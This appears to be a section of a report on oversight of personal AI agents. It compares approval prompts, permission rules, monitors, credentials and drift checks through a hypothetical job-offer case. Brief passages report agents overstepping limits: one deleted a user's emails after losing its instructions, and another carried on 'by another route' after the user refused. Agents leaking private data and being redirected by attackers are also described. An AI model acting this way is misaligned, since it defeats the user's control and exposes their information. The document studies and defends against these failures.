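### Which actions need approval

*Autonomy Matters* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework by Feng and colleagues that defines five levels of automation by the user's role.

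| Ruth's role | What happens to the job offer |
|---|---|
| Operator | She writes the reply, and the agent looks up details when she asks |
| Collaborator | She and the agent write the reply together |
| Consultant | The agent plans and writes the reply, asking for her views along the way |
| Approver | The agent handles everything and needs only her consent to accept |
| Observer | The agent accepts, and she can watch or try to stop it |

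One agent can work at different levels for different tasks. Ruth might be just an observer when it arranges lunches but insist on being the operator for contracts. Some companies already separate tasks this way. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's web agent Operator asked before taking actions with real consequences, made users watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks.

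These limits should not exist only in the prompt, because an agent may lose them, as Summer Yue's did before it deleted her emails. A firmer design puts a separate program between the model and its tools. When the model tries to send an email, the program blocks it unless Ruth's rules allow it, even if the model has lost those rules or an attacker has given it other instructions.

The program still has to recognise what each request would do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a prototype that sorts tools by consequences such as spending money or sending information. In a simulation, the prototype failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. It also classified each tool by its general description, so it could not distinguish an email accepting a job from one arranging lunch. Ruth would be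 safer with a cruder rule that nothing goes to a prospective employer without her approval.

Some violations are visible only in the history of a task. For example, a request to send "background.pdf" looks harmless, even if the agent made that career summary from Ruth's payslips weeks ago. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, built a monitor that records which files went into each new file and checks the result against the user's original instruction. Blocking the requests it flagged reduced one agent's harmful actions from 43.3% of test cases to 5.0%, with little loss of legitimate work.

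### How well people review what an agent shows them

In the main study of privacy review, Zhang and colleagues asked 300 Americans to write a reply or post in one of six situations, then showed them an agent's version. Every agent version disclosed something sensitive. In one situation, a friend wanted help with a job opening, and the agent revealed another candidate's traumatic experience. The researchers mentioned privacy only after participants had said which version they preferred.

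On average, participants' own drafts disclosed 15.7% of the items they later rated as harmful to share. The versions they chose disclosed 38.4%, or 55.0% if "both are good" counts as accepting the agent's version. Only 28.3% of participants noticed the privacy problem and rejected the agent's version because of it. Most of the others judged the drafts on qualities such as tone and wording.

These figures don't show how often current agents leak, because the models were old and the researchers selected drafts that leaked. The researchers didn't ask participants to look for leaks, but participants had just written their own reply, which probably made them more attentive than someone clearing an inbox. Nearly two-thirds said they wanted to review an agent's messages before it sent them, so many people want a safeguard they may not use well.

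*Autonomy Matters* also reports the experiment in which an agent spoke for people in a group chat, using their private information. For all 150 people whose agent could use all their information, the agent revealed at least one item they had marked private, yet 37% did not think it had revealed anything sensitive. Of the 65 who noticed and were able to edit the messages, 58 removed at least one sensitive item.

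That experiment also compared three levels of automation. Some people approved every message, some approved only messages that a second model had flagged as sensitive, and some could only watch. When the agent could use all of a person's data, approving only flagged messages rather than every message lowered privacy concern by 0.79 points on a seven-point scale and raised trust by 0.49, but did not significantly change willingness to use the agent. However, the researchers replaced 11 participants because, for them, the second model had missed something sensitive and never flagged anything correctly, so the results reflect how people feel when that model has worked for them at least once.

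Better approval prompts can help. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the next action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact file, recipient and other details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
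| Those details, the original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

For Ruth, the last version would quote her instruction about recruiters and then state that the attachment was made from her payslips. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from rearranging that information could be due to chance, since each group had only 20 people. Real reviewers might also do worse than these volunteers, because an agent that is nearly always right gives them little reason to stay alert.

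### Standing rules and tired reviewers

A user might avoid constant prompts by setting rules in advance. Yan tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through 18 simulated actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve every action, and another only those a model had flagged, which included all seven. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

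The people who wrote rules stopped 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for those who were asked to approve every action and 54% for those who relied on the model's flags. The rule writers set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Their 16 "never" rules blocked every action those rules covered.

The simulation put no real money or messages at risk, and some participants may have wanted the lounge pass. Yan also assigned some later recruits directly to the rule-writing group, which weakens the comparison. Still, "ask" postpones a decision to a time when the user may be busier. Job offers are rare, so Ruth can choose "never" and send any acceptance herself, which would take her about a minute.

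People also get tired of being asked for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents working with files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. Some users had turned off approval because a single session could involve hundreds of prompts. Other agents ask the user to approve a plan instead of each step, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). If Ruth had approved a plan on Monday to accept anything above $90,000, the agent could still have followed it on Thursday, even though by then she had a new reason to stay.

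Fatigue is a particular problem for an imitation agent that learns from its user's answers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated clicks on "allow" may reflect tiredness or deadlines, and should not count by themselves as a wish for the software to make the same choice in future. An agent trained on Ruth's hurried approvals might conclude that she agrees to most things. One person interviewed for the paper refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. Ruth's refusal should therefore cover the goal as well as the particular email. Otherwise, the agent might still tell the company that she is "very keen" and will confirm soon.

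A provider could check whether users are still paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output and tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. Ruth might occasionally get a test draft that reveals her salary, and the software would block it even if she approved it. If she approved several of these, the agent could require more than her approval before sending sensitive messages. The tests would give her more drafts to read.

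### Asking only when the answer matters

Branwen proposes to address fatigue by making questions rare. In *Guardian Angels*, he aims for "zero wasted interruptions", but he would not trust an agent that never asks. He thinks people will keep paying attention if every question is hard and worth answering.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a rule for choosing such questions. The value of a question *q* is

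VoI(*q*) = Σ p(*y*) V(*b*ᵧ) − V(*b*),

where V(*b*) is the expected result of the best action given the agent's current beliefs, p(*y*) is the probability of answer *y*, and V(*b*ᵧ) is the expected result once the agent has taken that answer into account. The agent asks only if this value is greater than the cost of interrupting the user.

Suppose Ruth's agent is 95% sure that she wants the job, and a wrong decision either way would be as bad as 1,000 interruptions. The expected harm of acting alone is 0.05 × 1,000, or 50 interruptions, while asking her takes only one, so it should ask. If it is equally sure that she wants soup for lunch, and a mistake would be as bad as two interruptions, the expected harm is only 0.1 interruptions, so it should order the soup. A rule based only on confidence would treat the two cases alike.

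The weakness is that the agent estimates its own confidence. If it were 99.95% sure about the job, the expected harm of accepting would fall to half that of an interruption, and it would accept without asking. It could easily be that sure, because Ruth's archive is full of complaints about a manager who has now left.

This calculation also counts only the information in Ruth's answer. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) also allows for the permission an answer can give an agent. By that standard, asking Ruth is worthwhile even if the agent knows exactly what she will say, because only her actual "yes" authorises it to act. Contracts should therefore require her approval, whatever the result of the calculation.

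Studies with simulated users suggest that agents can ask less. Dong and colleagues' rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 test conditions. When Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) later adapted it for customer service in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, it did not reduce the demands on users' attention and slightly reduced the agents' success. A simple limit of one to three questions per task worked better, reducing those demands by 36% to 73% while keeping 86% to 94% of the agents' original score. Mandatory confirmations did not count towards the limit, so an agent could follow it and still have to ask about a contract.

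Real users seem to like well-timed questions. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 81% of 48 participants preferred confirming an agent's work at selected points to confirming it only at the end, and they finished tasks 13.5% faster.

### Several copies with limited powers

Ruth could also divide the work among several copies. One might arrange meetings using her calendar and work emails, while another chatted with friends using their past conversations. Neither could read her payslips or accept a contract. This would follow Hurshman and colleagues' view that digital duplicates should be tools for particular contexts.

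In O'Reilly's *A home for personal context*, technologist Duncan Davidson makes a similar case for separating work, family and public information. He wants one complete view of his own life but thinks "no agent should have one". Separate copies might also sound more natural, because people write differently to family than to colleagues.

Separate copies lack each other's context. A work copy that had no information about Joel's illness could not reveal it, even indirectly, but it might book his presentation on the day of his chemotherapy. To avoid this, the copies could share when he is unavailable without sharing why. Nobody seems to have tested whether people can manage several copies of themselves, each with its own permissions and mistakes to correct.

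### Proving the agent's authority and saying that AI wrote the message

The company offering Ruth a job needs a way to know whether her agent can speak for her. An email from her account proves only that somebody or something has access to it. Under the US E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract isn't invalid just because software helped to form it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person it binds. If the agent accepted the offer, Ruth might therefore have to argue about whether she had authorised it to do so.

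A digital credential could establish in advance whether Ruth's agent may accept a job offer. Ruth's phone would sign a statement naming her agent, what it may do and when its authority ends. The company's software would verify the signature and check that she had not withdrawn the credential. If the credential allowed the agent to arrange interviews but not accept offers, the company would know to ignore any acceptance the agent sent. A clone of Ruth made by someone else would have no credential. But the signature would still be valid if an attacker tricked her real agent into misusing a power she had given it.

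Telling recipients that an AI wrote a message gives them another reason to check it. They may not notice on their own, and most of the friends in Wellyanto and colleagues' study did not. A useful label would also state whether the user had approved the message, so that an employer who saw "sent automatically" would know to call Ruth before preparing a contract. Even a message labeled "approved by Ruth" may still contain mistakes, because reviewers miss many of them.

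Users may have reasons to leave the label off. One participant in the privacy-review study thought his mother would be hurt to learn that he was using AI to write to her. If a provider let users remove the label, they would probably remove it from the personal messages where it matters most.

### A portrait the user can correct

Davidson's proposal gives the user a single profile that different agents can request permission to read. Every entry records its source and history. When an agent notices something about the user, it submits a proposal, which the user can accept, change or reject. The profile keeps the date when somebody recorded a fact separate from the period when it was true, and the user can export everything as plain text. Ruth's might include these entries:

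| Entry | Source | Status | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never tell recruiters my salary | Written by Ruth in March | Instruction | Never |
| Works in payroll | Her CV | Confirmed fact | When she changes jobs |
| Wants to leave her job | Guess from 41 messages to friends | Awaiting her review | After 90 days |

With these entries, the software could refuse to act on the third until Ruth confirmed it. She could also see that the guess came from messages about her manager and reject it now that he has left.

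Davidson has built early prototypes but has not reported a user study. *Ask Less, Ask Better* tested one part of the idea with simulated users. Its agent kept the user's exact words in a record that the model could add to but not rewrite, and kept its own summary separately. This separation, together with a review of each proposed question, reduced the demands on users' attention by a further 13% with little loss of success. The memory lasted only one session, so the test could not show what would happen as a profile aged.

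Correcting a profile doesn't guarantee that the agent will be accurate. Fell's energy agents still gave some wrong answers after their users edited the descriptions behind them. Davidson would also let agents keep their private inferences outside the shared profile. Ruth could delete "wants to leave her job", and her agent could still act on it or infer it again from the same 41 messages the next day. The software would have to record that she rejected the guess as well as delete it.

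Users could more easily leave a provider that handled such corrections badly if they could export the profile. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Future of Personal AI* warns that companies may otherwise keep exclusive control of the lasting knowledge about a person that makes an agent useful.

### Checking for drift

A user could ask a friend to read 20 messages from their chat and pick out the ten that the agent wrote. If the friend can do this easily, their reasons may show what to fix, such as too many emojis. But friends mostly recognise each other by manner, so an agent could pass this check while expressing opinions the user gave up years ago. A better imitation would also be harder for everyone else to detect.

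Another check would compare the agent's predictions with the user's real choices. *screencasts could be scalable data evals for single user*, a draft proposal, suggests replaying part of someone's browsing that the model has not seen and testing whether it predicts what they did. Ruth's agent could predict 20 of her ordinary decisions a month and keep the predictions hidden from her until she has decided. An agent that is right 80% of the time would still get 12 or fewer correct in about one month in 30 by chance, so one bad month would not mean much, but several would be a good reason to reduce what the agent may do alone.

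The agent could also word its messages to remind Ruth that it may be wrong. "Your messages up to last week suggest you would accept" is easier to question than "I'm delighted to accept". In their framework for self-clones, Shirvani and colleagues discuss stating an AI's limits at the start, but they have not tested whether such wording makes people more careful. Warnings did not help in the experiments on biased writing suggestions, so careful wording may not achieve much on its own.

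### The job offer under each control

| Control | What happens to the offer | Evidence from users |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before sending | Ruth can stop the acceptance, but may miss the salary | Several experiments; reviewers often miss problems |
| "Never" rule outside the prompt | The software can't send it | One simulation; few people chose "never" |
| Asking only when it matters | The agent asks, unless it is overconfident | Mostly simulated users |
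| Limited-purpose copies | The copy that arranges meetings passes the offer to her | Proposal |
| Signed credential | The company rejects an unauthorised acceptance | Proposal |
| AI label | The company knows to check with her | Some reactions to known clones; no test of whether recipients check |
| Editable profile | Ruth sees a guess that she wants to leave | Small studies of correction; no long-term test |
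| Drift checks | Repeated wrong predictions reduce the agent's powers | Proposal |
| Wording that admits error | She sees a prediction based on old messages | Proposal |

The "never" rule protects Ruth best from an unwanted acceptance, as long as the software recognises the email as one, but it doesn't help her decide whether to accept. An approval prompt may even influence her decision, because the first thing she sees is a fluent acceptance in her own voice.

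The agent could put off the draft until Ruth has decided. Forethought's *Design Sketches* proposes software that briefs people on a decision, asks probing questions and pushes back where that would help. For Ruth, the agent might compare the salaries and notice periods, then ask whether anything had changed at work since she last complained about her manager. That question would give her a reason to mention the resignation, which the agent could not have found by searching her archive.
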